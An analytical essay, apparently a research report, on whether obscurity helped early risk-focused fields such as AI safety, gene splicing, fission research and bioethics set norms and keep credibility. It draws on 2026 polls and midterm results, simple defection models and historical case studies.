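In 2023 some people in the field worried that their campaign had succeeded too early. If dangerous AI was more than ten years away, the public might look back from 2028 and find the warnings silly. By then AI would have brought obvious benefits and the ordinary harms that AI ethics researchers had predicted, but not human extinction. Politicians who had staked their reputations on the warnings would feel foolish just as the real danger was approaching. The suggested precautions were to admit openly that the timing was uncertain and to avoid antagonising the ethics researchers. Others replied that AI would keep improving and that the public would remain worried.

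So far the optimistic reply has held up better. A political reaction came in 2025, when President Trump revoked Biden's order and Vice-President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that hand-wringing about safety wouldn't win the AI future. But Vance objected that regulation would hold back a promising industry, not that a predicted catastrophe had failed to arrive. By autumn 2026 fear of AI was widespread. In *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a September survey by the Quinnipiac University Poll, 73% of Americans were concerned about AI's potential threat to human survival, and 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies.

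The worry could still come true, since 2028 is more than a year away and people may tire of warnings if nothing terrible happens. The advice about ethics researchers already looks sound, because voters in 2026 responded mostly to harms they could see around them.

### What Americans told pollsters

Other surveys also show public unease. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report that 64% of Americans in an October poll thought AI was developing too fast, while 27% thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it too slow. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports that about eight in ten wanted the government to prioritize keeping AI under human control, and a similar share wanted it to prioritize protecting workers. Few thought either party was better at handling AI. But CBS News' *Will AI harm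 humans?* (2026) finds that Americans would rather slow AI down than stop it.

In these polls, Americans broadly agree with the AI safety field's central warning, even though many people in Washington distrust those who first gave it. This is partial evidence against the idea that years of obscurity damaged the field's credibility. However, the polls asked about AI, not AI safety researchers. Akshyae Singh, who trains people to make videos about AI safety, told Transformer that outside Washington and Silicon Valley the usual reaction to the field is "Who are you guys?" People who have never heard of a group have no reason to distrust it or to take its advice on what a law should contain.

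Concern about AI also rarely decides a vote. Hashim and colleagues cite an October poll by The New York Times and Siena in which less than 0.5% of voters named AI or data centres as their most important issue. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, 3% called AI the country's most important problem. After the election, the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan put AI at 1% of what drove people's votes (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). Yet Gage reports an NBC exit poll in which 56% said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) concluded from such answers that the subject had been a top issue.

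Most of the difference comes from how the questions were asked. A voter who has to choose one issue is far more likely to name the economy than AI, but the same voter can call several issues major factors. The exit poll also combined AI with data centres, which people may oppose because of their electricity bills. The high figure shows how many people had AI in mind at all, but the low figures are better evidence of what decided votes.

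### The November 2026 elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) doubts that AI decided many votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Mills reports that opponents of data centres won 40 of 41 local contests.

The AI industry's spending on the midterms did badly. Gage counts $72.3 million spent by AI-focused super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections, with $27.9 million coming from industry groups and $44.4 million from groups favouring regulation. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, found that the AI super PACs were changing tactics even before the vote because of hostility from both parties. Leading the Future made its largest general election bet on Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina whom her opponent nicknamed "Data Center Darline", and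 she lost. Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*.

The groups that celebrated may not have caused much of this. The Democrats whom Gage lists as backed by Public First won and most of its Republicans lost, as one would expect in a Democratic landslide regardless of views on AI. In one Florida district, Leading the Future supported the winning Democrat and Public First supported the losing Republican. Two populist groups that attack candidates for their links to the AI industry claimed that all eleven of their targets lost. Jon Husted of Ohio is on both groups' lists, so only ten people lost, nine of them Republicans. Gage warns that the effect of the money is hard to separate from that of the Democratic wave.

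Some campaigns connect the early field with the new politics. Wiener won a House seat in San Francisco with Public First's support. Transformer's *The AI midterm races to watch* reports that many of Leading the Future's backers despised him for SB 1047 and SB 53. In Montana, a campaign advertisement showed Christiano, who had been teaching a simulated robot to do backflips nine years earlier, warning that AI might cause human extinction.

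Hashim now expects Congress to pass a strong law in the first few months of 2027, with compulsory testing and approval of the most powerful models. If Democrats end up with 56 Senate seats, which he thought possible the morning after the vote, they will need four Republicans to overcome a filibuster. They would also need Trump's signature, and he has resisted slowing AI development. Hashim thinks the midterm defeat may change Trump's mind, but this is a guess. In *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics*, Leicht had advised anyone who wanted AI legislation to prepare for the months right after the midterms, because he expected the next round of primaries to end the opportunity again.

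## Did small, little-known communities set norms and watch their members better?

Biologists followed the 1974 moratorium on gene splicing, but AI companies kept competing after some of their leaders signed a principle against racing. The biologists were few, hardly anyone outside their field was paying attention when they started, and most depended on the NIH for money. These conditions often occur together, so it is easy to credit obscurity for effects that came from a small membership or a shared funder.

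### Why numbers matter

Suppose a field agrees not to do a dangerous experiment, and each of *n* laboratories has a 2% chance of doing it anyway. If they decide independently, the probability that none does the experiment is 0.98ⁿ, which is about 82% for 10 laboratories, 50% for 34 and 13% for 100. For 100 laboratories to do as well as 10, each one's chance of doing the experiment would have to be about 0.2%.

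The risk that a laboratory will defect also grows with time. Over a decade, ten laboratories have 100 yearly opportunities to defect. If the risk is 2% each time, the chance that none of them defects is only 13%. The gene-splicing moratorium lasted about seven months, so it was a much easier test than a permanent ban on mirror life would be.

A well-meaning laboratory can still break a restraint. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) analysed situations in which any member of a group can take a step that affects everyone. In their model, each member estimates whether the step would do good overall, and each estimate contains a random error. The most optimistic member effectively decides for everyone, even if the group is sensible on average. If the step would really do harm equal to one standard deviation of those errors,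 a person deciding alone has a 16% chance of wrongly judging it worthwhile. The chance that at least one member makes this mistake is about 50% in a group of four and 82% in a group of ten.

Members can avoid this *unilateralist's curse* by pooling their evidence, or by letting a vote or an institution decide, as the biologists did in 1974. If nobody else has gone ahead, a member who can't consult the others can still infer that she has probably overestimated the benefits.

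The unilateralist's curse also works in reverse, when any one member can block a step that would do good. University geoengineering researchers needed the cooperation of funders, advisers and local residents, any of whom could stop a test. This may have prevented some useful tests, while Make Sunsets launched its balloons without asking anyone.

Bostrom and colleagues admit that history doesn't clearly favour conformity. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, although most people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. *The Unilateralist's “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, an online reply, emphasises this admission. But people may remember only the mavericks who turned out to be right.

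Assuming that laboratories act independently is also a simplification, since they read the same journals, compete for the same prizes and react to the same news. Suppose that each laboratory has a 0.1% chance of defecting in nine years out of ten, but a 19% chance in the tenth, perhaps because a rival has announced a breakthrough. The average is still about 2%, but a restraint among 100 laboratories has an 81% chance of lasting a year, compared with 90% for 10 laboratories. Size matters much less than it does when laboratories act independently, and most of the danger comes from the bad year.

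### When colleagues can enforce a rule

People can enforce a rule on one another if they meet repeatedly, can see what the others do and can punish violations. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that manage their own shared resources, such as fisheries. Lenox (2003), in *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities*, cites her example of New England lobster fishers, who cut the buoys off the traps of anyone who overfishes. Scientists can punish one another by rejecting a paper, refusing to share materials or withholding a grant.

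But lobster fishers suffer if the lobsters run out, whereas an escaped virus would mostly harm strangers. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, noticed a similar problem in the chemical industry. Companies were protecting a shared reputation, which they could improve by changing public opinion of their factories without changing how the factories operated.

The chemical industry's main American trade association launched a code called Responsible Care in 1989, five years after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The code covered more than 100 management practices, but companies set their own targets and assessed their own progress. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a company for falling short.

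King and Lenox compared the toxic emissions of members and non-members from 1987 to 1996. Dirtier companies were more likely to join. Members then improved no faster than non-members, and possibly more slowly. The statistical models explain only a small part of the variation between companies, so the study is better evidence that the code didn't help than that it did harm. Members had contact at thousands of meetings a year, but that doesn't seem to have been enough to make the code work.

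American nuclear operators had more success with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects their plants. Ellis, a former head of INPO, lists numerical grades, pressure from the rest of the industry and the effect on insurance rates among the reasons it works. There were fewer nuclear operators than chemical companies, and they competed less. A federal regulator also oversaw them. By 2000 INPO had twice given the regulator its assessment of a plant, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown.

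Claims Journal (2010) called INPO "little-known", and INPO keeps its grades confidential. An obscure monitor can evidently work well, but INPO belonged to an industry that the public and the government were already watching closely.

### Szilard and the fission papers

The history of nuclear fission is close to a test of whether being small helps a community set norms when its members don't share a funder. Only a few laboratories could do the crucial experiments, and physicists tried twice to keep the results from being published.

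Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Nazi persecution, began worrying about nuclear chain reactions in 1933, before anyone knew how to produce one. In 1935 he proposed that physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves. According to Weart's *Scientists with a secret*, leading British physicists thought his reaction wouldn't work, and they were right about the form he then imagined. They also suspected he wanted to make money from his patent on it.

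In January 1939, Szilard learned in New York that uranium atoms could split. If each split released more than one neutron, those neutrons could split more atoms, which might make a bomb possible. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, thought this unlikely and answered "Nuts!" when Szilard asked for secrecy.

On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, whose team in Paris was working on the same question, to say that a cable would follow if the Americans agreed to stop publishing. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot about his work on fission, but didn't mention secrecy. No cable came, and in March Joliot's team published their finding that fission releases neutrons.

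They had not yet published the more important number, which was how many neutrons each fission released. By then the Columbia group had estimated about two. German troops invaded what was left of Czechoslovakia on 15 March, and a few days later Fermi reluctantly agreed to ask the *Physical Review* to hold the group's papers. At the end of the month Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled a plan to Paris. Authors would still send papers to journals to establish who had been first, but the journals would delay printing them, and cooperating laboratories would exchange manuscripts privately. Leading British physicists supported the plan, Niels Bohr went along despite doubting it would work, and a rival team in Washington promised to hold back its future papers.

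Joliot's team refused. They believed in open science and didn't expect anyone to build a bomb for many years. They also needed to publish first to get money for nuclear power research, and they doubted that everyone would keep to a pact whose only visible sponsors were two refugees. A misleading American news release had led them to think that the Washington team had already published their main result. The Columbia group published too, and on 22 April *Nature* printed the Joliot team's estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible, and scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments.

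The official American history, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, attributes Joliot's refusal to a letter in the *Physical Review* submitted before all the Americans had joined the plan. Weart's account is probably more reliable because he had access to Joliot's papers and to a member of Joliot's team. In both accounts, the French doubted that the others were withholding their results.

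Physicists tried again in 1940. The *Physical Review*'s editor, John Tate (1940), confirmed in February that he would hold Szilard's paper on reactors until Szilard released it. That spring Fermi and a student found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to keep the result quiet, but he kept it quiet after a senior colleague, George Pegram, asked him too. German physicists later wrongly concluded that carbon was unsuitable and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of.

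Individual promises still left gaps. In June two physicists at Berkeley published an essential step towards making plutonium because they hadn't seen its connection with fission. Scientists as far away as Britain protested. By then Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin was asking journal editors to send him any paper related to fission before they printed it. His committee circulated each paper to experts and advised the editor whether to hold it. Scientists whose papers were withheld could expect them to be published eventually, with the original date and an acknowledgement of their public spirit.

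Breit's committee had no legal power, but within weeks it controlled what American journals printed about fission. In an interview with Weart (*Gregory Breit*, 1975), Breit recalled that he left Szilard out of the group because of prejudice against Szilard.

The number of physicists hadn't changed much since 1939, and the public still wasn't paying much attention. The main change in the arrangements was that editors now sent fission papers to Breit's committee before printing them. Nearly every important American physics paper passed through Tate's office, so the committee could catch dangerous papers before publication, including those whose authors didn't realise the danger. Breit was also writing on behalf of a National Research Council committee, whereas the 1939 request had come mainly from Szilard and his friends. But the war may have mattered as much as the journals, because France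 was falling to Germany at the time, and some physicists who accepted censorship in June would have opposed it six months earlier.

The practical effect is uncertain. MIRI's *New report* (2015) concludes that Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project in expectation, but that this may not have mattered much because the project fell far behind for other reasons. In Grace's *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, the historian argues that even the failed attempt of 1939 got physicists thinking concretely about secrecy and prepared them for the system that followed.

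### The six cases compared

| Case | Approximate size | Shared funder | Who could defect | Did the norm hold? | Did it survive attention? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | About 150 at the 1975 conference | Yes, the NIH | Any laboratory with the technique, including companies | Yes, by participants' accounts | Yes, as funding conditions and local rules |
| Molecular nanotechnology | 12 drafters | No | Nobody, since the machines didn't exist | Untested | Untested |
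| Gain-of-function research | Perhaps a dozen laboratories | Largely the NIH in the US | Those laboratories and others abroad | For about a year, in 2012–13 | It began under attention, and government rules replaced it |
| Solar geoengineering | One or two papers a year before 2006 | No | Any prominent scientist, and later any start-up | Silence mostly held until 2006, and outdoor tests stayed rare | Among academics, but not companies |
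| Mirror life | 38 authors of the warning | Several funders | Nobody could yet finish an organism | So far | Too early to tell |
| AI safety | About 400 people in 2022 | Partly, but companies had other investors | Any well-funded company | Seldom, beyond MIRI's secrecy and the nine-month delay of GPT-2 | Company frameworks and then state laws replaced the early promises |

Small communities did somewhat better, but the number of people who can break a rule matters more than the number who agreed to it, and the two may differ greatly. AI safety was a tiny field, yet the companies its members hoped to restrain could raise money elsewhere and hire people who had never heard of its norms. Geoengineering was a smaller field still, and its researchers' silence ended soon after one Nobel laureate published an essay.

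According to Grace, the astronomer Martin Rees suspects that agreement was easier in 1975 because the field was small, and that competition and commercial pressure would make it harder now. She also reports that leading biologists became much more worried about gene splicing once less skilled scientists could do it. They may simply have trusted themselves more than others, but they were right that each additional laboratory was another chance for something to go wrong.

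A shared funder seems to help more than small numbers do. The NIH could enforce its guidelines because it controlled grants, although the guidelines weren't legally regulations. But a funder isn't essential. Biologists kept the moratorium before grants were conditional on such rules, and companies that didn't need NIH money followed the NIH guidelines anyway, partly because they feared their neighbours. Journal editors, insurers and angry neighbours can also penalise people who break the rules. AI companies faced no comparable pressure before 2023, since their investors wanted them to compete.

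Little evidence suggests that obscurity itself made people more restrained, though it may have made them more candid. Robert Pollack could object to Berg's experiment over the phone, and the mirror-life group could tell John Glass privately that his research might lead to disaster, without embarrassing anyone in public. But people can also speak privately about work that reporters are covering, and candour often changed nothing, as when OpenAI's co-founders told Sam Altman they didn't fully trust him. James Watson also used private pressure to get viruses from a colleague who wanted precautions.

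Informal monitoring also worked badly across fields, as the early enthusiasm for mirror bacteria showed. It did not bring the bird flu experiments to the US biosecurity board before they were finished.

### Cheap promises and the threat of regulation

A sceptic could say that these norms held mainly where following them required little sacrifice. Berg's committee chose a moratorium that most colleagues would accept, and the geneticist George Church told Grace that the later rules were "not very hard" to follow. Following the mirror-life warning meant giving up work that most biologists couldn't do anyway. Joliot's team, which had money and scientific priority at stake, refused to comply.

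This is mostly right, but there are exceptions. David Baltimore set aside his polio research, and for about a year influenza researchers held off on experiments they wanted to do. A stronger counterexample is the norm against testing vaccines by deliberately infecting vaccinated volunteers. Korzekwa estimates that such trials might have brought COVID-19 vaccines into use more than a month sooner and saved many thousands of lives. Yet nobody ran one for a COVID-19 vaccine until regulators had approved several vaccines tested in the usual way. The norm did society great harm, although it isn't clear how much any company would have gained by breaking it. It also operated in full public view, with ethics boards to enforce it, so it isn't evidence that obscurity helps.

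Organisers can also reduce what people lose by complying. Szilard suggested paying young physicists who gave up publications, and Breit offered to preserve their claim to have been first. In the simple model above, cutting each laboratory's chance of defecting from 2% to 0.2% protects a field of 100 laboratories about as well as shrinking it to 10 would. Rewarding people for holding back is usually easier than shrinking a field that much.

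The threat of regulation gives members more to lose by breaking a community's norms, and politicians seldom threaten to regulate a technology that few people have heard of. Scientists faced that threat at Asilomar in 1975 and when influenza researchers paused their work in 2012. Jennifer Nash finds that trade associations also imposed environmental codes in industries that the public and government already distrusted or thought unsafe. Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* reports that effective programmes rely on pressure from campaigners or the threat of government action, and that the more successful ones often have outsiders check compliance.

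The checks matter because a threat alone may lead companies only to improve their publicity. Chemical companies faced a hostile public when they wrote Responsible Care, yet King and Lenox found no benefit from joining. The AI companies' 2023 safety frameworks also left each company to judge itself.

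## Did obscurity cost credibility and fix early choices in place?

AI companies wrote the first safety frameworks for themselves, and three American states later built laws around them. The early choice may have become too hard to undo, or published frameworks may have been what companies and legislators could both accept, in which case the same laws would have followed from any starting point. Economists and political scientists have worked out fairly precisely when the order of events affects the outcome.

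### How an early choice gets harder to reverse

In *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, the political scientist Paul Pierson (2000) prefers to use "path dependence" for processes in which each step along a path makes another step in the same direction more likely, because staying on the path becomes more rewarding compared with the alternatives. Economists call this *increasing returns*. This meaning is narrower than the loose one, which is little more than that history matters.

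Pierson illustrates path dependence with an urn that holds one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this until the urn is full. The final share of red can be anything from almost none to almost all, and nobody can predict it at the start. But within any one trial, the share soon settles.

If the first draw is red, the urn holds two red balls and one black, and the expected final share of red rises from 50% to 67%. Three red draws at the start raise it to 80% and give red about a 94% chance of ending in the majority. Once the urn holds 50 balls of each colour, a red draw raises the expected share only from 50% to 50.5%. Correcting the balance also becomes harder as the urn grows. After three red draws, adding three black balls makes the colours equal, but if the urn has grown to 1,000 balls and is still 80% red,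 equalising them takes 600.

By contrast, three heads at the start of 1,000 coin tosses raise the expected share of heads from 50% to only 50.15%, because the later tosses don't depend on the earlier ones.

The economist Brian Arthur identified four conditions that produce increasing returns, and all of them can occur in a young research field. The first is high set-up costs, since people who have paid for an institute or journal want to keep using it. The second is learning, because people get better at whatever they practise. The third is coordination, since a technical vocabulary is more useful when more colleagues share it. The fourth is expectations, which can be self-fulfilling when students choose the topic they think will offer jobs.

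*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) showed that chance events can commit an economy to a technology that isn't necessarily the best, and that ordinary taxes or subsidies may not dislodge it. Something similar could happen in research. Suppose half of all new researchers prefer approach A and half prefer B. Each researcher gains five points for working on their preferred approach, plus one point for each colleague already using the approach they choose. Once A has over five more users than B, even newcomers who prefer B will choose A, and B never gains another recruit. As in Arthur's model, the order in which people arrive can decide which approach wins.

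The economists Liebowitz and Margolis objected that an early mistake matters only if somebody could have avoided it with the knowledge available then. They also thought such mistakes were rare, because investors can profit by backing a better alternative. Pierson answered that nobody can patent an institution or raise venture capital to build one. He also thought mistakes take longer to correct in politics than in markets, because politicians focus on the near future and design many institutions to resist change. His reply seems right for fields that depend on grants, where no investor profits from backing a neglected approach.

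### What a small field can fix in place

The examples below differ in how clearly each early choice outlasted the reasons for it.

| What may become fixed | Example | Evidence that it stuck |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of the risk | Biologists at Asilomar in 1975 discussed laboratory safety and left out weapons and human genetic engineering | Weak: a citizen board in Cambridge, with no loyalty to the scientists, also kept to a narrow question |
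| Vocabulary | "Grey goo" in molecular nanotechnology | Strong: Drexler had designed factories without self-copying assemblers by 1992, but Foresight's 2004 rules still centred on self-replication |
| Membership | AI safety's dependence on effective altruists | Mixed: the field has broadened, but slowly |
| Funders | The NIH's double role as funder and overseer of gain-of-function research | Fairly strong: senators proposed an independent panel in 2024, but funding agencies still make the final decisions |
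| Favoured remedy | Company safety frameworks in AI | Unclear: states kept the frameworks, but companies had already accepted them |

Membership is the item critics of AI safety discuss most. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) summarises an ethnography by Ahmed and colleagues, who observed the field's forums, forecasting platforms and prize competitions. They found that close networks and shared jargon gave a fairly small group a lot of influence over policy but created a risk that everyone would think alike. The group relied heavily on trust and reputation, which resembles Arthur's coordination effect because a good reputation within a network becomes more useful as the network grows.

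*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) likewise describes effective altruism as a heavy influence on the field's direction. But according to *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), AI safety responded to such criticism by adding work on technical governance and the safety of whole systems.

Funders can also change their minds. The first conservative public-interest law firms in the United States were organised by region and relied on local businessmen, who tended to drop their free-market principles when state intervention helped their own companies. In 1980 Michael Horowitz wrote a report for the Scaife Foundation that criticised almost all of this work. By the 1990s conservative foundations had moved their money to groups such as the Federalist Society, a network of conservative law students and lawyers, and to newer law firms that won more important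 cases. Open Philanthropy takes this history from the political scientist Steven Teles, who found that change came from new organisations, while the old ones changed much later or not at all. A few large funders can therefore reverse an early choice quite quickly if someone persuades them it was wrong.

### How outsiders took over medical ethics

Bioethics is the best example of early work proving useful. From 1903 until the 1970s, the American Medical Association let doctors interpret its ethical principles for themselves. The historian Robert Baker argues that this left American medicine without a moral authority when it needed one. In the 1960s, heart transplants and abuses in experiments on patients raised questions that doctors couldn't settle by conscience alone, but most doctors saw ethical analysis as a distraction from treating people.

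Theologians were the first outsiders to take up these questions, and philosophers and lawyers followed. In 1969 Daniel Callahan and Willard Gaylin founded the Hastings Center, with substantial early money from the Rockefeller Foundation. In 1971 the Kennedy Foundation paid for an institute at Georgetown University, which had 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students within three years. Luke Muehlhauser, who wrote Open Philanthropy's review, estimates that funders spent $10 million to $20 million on the field from the late 1960s through the 1970s. The money paid for things such as salaries, workshops, a library and a journal. He suspects that the field would have grown much more slowly without this funding, but he can't be sure.

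Doctors had a chance to take part and mostly declined. In 1968 Senator Walter Mondale held hearings on a proposed commission to study the ethics of new medical techniques. Christiaan Barnard, who had just performed the first human heart transplant, told him the commission would be an insult to American doctors. Barnard's teacher, Owen Wangensteen, said that "the fellow who holds the apple can peel it best" and that he couldn't see how theologians, lawyers or philosophers would help.

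Mondale persisted, and largely because of his interest, a national commission on research with human subjects began work in 1974. He was also one of the Hastings Center's first fellows, so the bioethicists had an ally in the Senate as well as some expertise. The commission hired Tom Beauchamp, a philosopher at the Georgetown institute, to write its main statement of principles, the Belmont Report. He was already writing a textbook, *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, with James Childress. The textbook set out four principles for readers to weigh: respect for a patient's autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm, and justice. Government policy and medical teaching thus drew on the same person's ideas. Members of the early bioethics societies also served as expert witnesses in court, according to *1997*, the professional society ASBH's history of its own founding.

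By 1984, 84% of American medical schools required a course in medical ethics, up from none of those that answered the 1972 survey. Publishers hadn't produced textbooks when there was no market for them, so instructors used the one Beauchamp and Childress had ready. In a 1983 survey of larger hospitals, only 4.3% had ethics committees. That year a presidential commission published a model law for setting up such committees, and by 1985 the figure was 60%. The rise is so steep that the two surveys may not be comparable, but committees clearly became more common.

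Baker's comparison with Europe suggests that doctors' neglect mattered more than the money. European hospitals had the same new machines and dilemmas, but medical societies there had never given up authority over ethics. The Royal Dutch Medical Association negotiated the practice of euthanasia with legal authorities and gave bioethicists no major part. Britain's health service quietly limited dialysis to younger patients. Keeping outsiders away preserved doctors' authority, but it didn't obviously produce better ethics.

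Being ready early isn't always enough. Supporters of free-market economics also spent decades developing their ideas before the economic troubles of the 1970s gave them an opening. Muehlhauser thinks the biggest reason they succeeded was that big business and wealthy people stood to benefit from the ideas and paid to spread them. Bioethics had no such backers, which makes its success more impressive.

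### Did bioethics fix one approach in place?

Doctors objected to the new field of bioethics mainly because outsiders were intruding on their work and reducing their authority at the bedside. Some critics also complained that the field had made one way of thinking compulsory. One of them, Tom Koch, argued in 2012 that bioethicists far from the patient were forcing complicated cases into a few simple principles.

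Callahan, who helped found the field, reached a similar view. *Strategic Ambiguity* (Schütz, 2023) quotes his complaint that the four principles had "a kind of blocking function" and kept larger questions from coming up. Philosophers, doctors and lawyers came to dominate the field, while theologians and historians lost their places. Callahan had wanted to ask what new biology would do to society, but found that people in the field were more interested in improving consent forms.

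This looks like path dependence, since the textbook trained the teachers who later assigned it. But the principles might have won even if someone else had written the first textbook, because other pressures favoured them too. Callahan himself had demanded in 1973 that the field find shared principles "with all haste", because doctors needed quick answers. He later admitted that it was harder to raise money for the broader questions. The Wilson Quarterly's *The Transformation of Bioethics* adds that an ethic of individual choice suited American individualism, and that lawyers and analytic philosophers favoured it.

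Muehlhauser's account suggests that the early laws of bioethics have had a more lasting influence than its founders' ideas. Bioethicists today hold more varied views than the founders did, and many are openly utilitarian, but the early statutes and court decisions still have an outsized effect.

Bioethics is also a doubtful example of work on a risk the public hadn't noticed. Barnard was the most famous surgeon in the world when he testified, so the public had noticed what medicine could now do. The bioethicists benefited because doctors neglected the subject. A small group studying a risk that the experts already take seriously shouldn't expect the same opportunity.

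### Four reasons to distrust an early group

Cologna, Mede and colleagues (2025) surveyed 71,922 people for *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries* and found that trust in scientists was moderately high but uneven. Of the respondents, 78% thought scientists were qualified to do important research, 57% thought most scientists were honest, 56% thought most cared about people's well-being, and 42% believed that scientists pay attention to other people's views. A group that warns of a danger can therefore seem competent and still not be trusted.

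Some groups lack scientific standing, and this can hurt them. *'Follow the science'* reports that trust sometimes depends more on perceived competence than on other qualities. But obscurity doesn't seem to be why these groups lack standing. Drexler was famous long before chemists took him seriously, if they ever did, and both his followers and the cryonicists had trouble mainly because their science was unproven. The mirror-life group recruited eminent scientists before it went public, so a quiet period can give a group time to gain standing.

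Apparent self-interest is harder to separate from obscurity. In *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025) asked 1,716 American adults to rate scientists on a five-point scale. AI scientists scored 2.97 for trustworthiness, against 3.56 for scientists in general. The gap for competence was less than half as large, at 3.65 against 3.91. The lowest score, 2.33, was for a question about unintended consequences. Americans seem to doubt AI scientists' judgement and motives more than their ability.

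That survey didn't ask specifically about people who warn of AI's dangers. Distrust of AI developers might help those people, but some of the best-known warnings came from the developers themselves. Politics explained little of the distrust. Liberals and conservatives differed by only 0.28 points in their views of AI scientists, compared with 0.85 for scientists in general. *AI Topline* (2026), a national survey by the University of Wisconsin–Madison, also found that Americans weren't polarised over AI, though they divided by party over whether scientists keep the public's interests in mind.

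The hostility that AI safety researchers met in Washington therefore reflected more than public opinion. Some of their critics wanted to avoid regulation, just as the trade association that opposed Drexler wanted to keep its members' products from being associated with grey goo. Those critics would have attacked any group that got in their way. The quiet years gave them true stories to use, about a single dominant donor and friends who funded one another. If the field had drawn on more donors and kept publishing its conflicts of interest, the attacks would probably have come anyway but done less damage.

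The most likely harm of obscurity is that affected people are excluded, since they can't ask to join a discussion they haven't heard of. *Whose Safety?* (2026) criticizes AI companies for designing their safety frameworks internally, without democratic deliberation or consulting communities. That fairly describes how the frameworks began. The paper also repeats an argument by Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres that the movement's intellectual roots are connected to eugenics. Even if they are right, that history doesn't show whether a particular safety test works, though it may explain why some people don't want the movement to decide what counts as safe.

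People can also be excluded from decisions about a technology that isn't obscure. Harvard's team chose a launch site in Sweden before anyone had consulted the Saami, although solar geoengineering had by then been in the news for well over a decade.

Obscurity should reduce only one source of distrust, predictions that seem to fail, because few people hear the early forecasts. Drexler's grey goo scenario appeared in a popular book, and he was never able to dissociate himself from it. The biologists' public fears about gene splicing didn't come true either, but the biologists kept a fairly good reputation, probably because they relaxed their rules as the evidence came in. People who warn about AI have made their most alarming predictions in public since 2023, so if those predictions later look foolish, the earlier obscurity won't have caused the loss of credibility.

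### Does early public participation help?

Two scholars of innovation argue in The Conversation that nanotechnology avoided a backlash like the one against genetically modified crops because its leaders involved outsiders early. American officials brought in educators, activists and researchers from other fields, and the 2003 nanotechnology law made broad participation official policy. One of the writers, Andrew Maynard, helped lead the government's work on nanotechnology's health and environmental risks, so he knows the history well but is also judging his own efforts. The article doesn't compare nanotechnology with a similar technology whose leaders consulted nobody, and the public may instead have lost interest because most nanotechnology ended up inside ordinary products.

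Lobbyists got Congress to drop the study of Drexler's machines from the same law, so a commitment to hearing many views didn't protect a topic that the industry disliked.

Cambridge and Somerville offer a better comparison. Gene-splicing companies met less opposition in Cambridge, which had debated the subject publicly, than in Somerville, though Cambridge's need for jobs may explain part of the difference. The debate may have increased trust more than it changed the rules, since the city's review board kept most of the scientists' system.

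Prior discussions with members of the public about the British balloon test of a geoengineering hose did nothing to satisfy the campaigners who opposed it. This is evidence against the view that obscurity cost credibility. Consultation may reassure the people who take part without persuading anyone else.

The value of a consultation depends largely on whether the organisers are prepared to change their plans. The biotechnology researchers interviewed for *Safe and Sound?* were aware of risks in their own field but imagined the public as less informed and much more preoccupied with risk. Some of the communication they described went only from scientists to the public. Researchers who see a consultation as a chance to correct people's mistakes are unlikely to learn anything from it.

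Cologna and colleagues suggest that people may doubt scientists whose priorities don't reflect their own concerns, which is a plausible reason to ask about those concerns early. But they treat openness to others' views as one component of trust, so their survey can't show that becoming more open would make people trust scientists more.

### Which cost was larger?

In these cases, credibility problems were more common than early choices becoming fixed. Most of the credibility problems had causes other than obscurity, and some were repairable. The bioethicists had no medical standing in 1969, but within about 15 years nearly every medical school was teaching their subject. Gain-of-function researchers fared worse, though they became a political target more because of a pandemic than because of obscurity.

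Early choices lasted longest when they became part of a law, a textbook or an agency's powers, but obscurity explains few of these cases. The term "grey goo", for example, stuck because a popular book had made it famous. The NIH's double role as funder and overseer of research is a more plausible example of obscurity's effect, because it began with the Asilomar rules in 1975, before Congress had taken much interest. Politicians who later wanted independent oversight had to take power from an agency that already had the staff and procedures.

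Bioethics gained credibility and narrowed for the same reason, which was that commissions, hospitals and medical schools wanted guidance they could apply. Four principles that fit on one page made bioethicists useful to them. If the field had kept Callahan's larger questions open, it would have been broader, but the government might have found it much less helpful in 1974.
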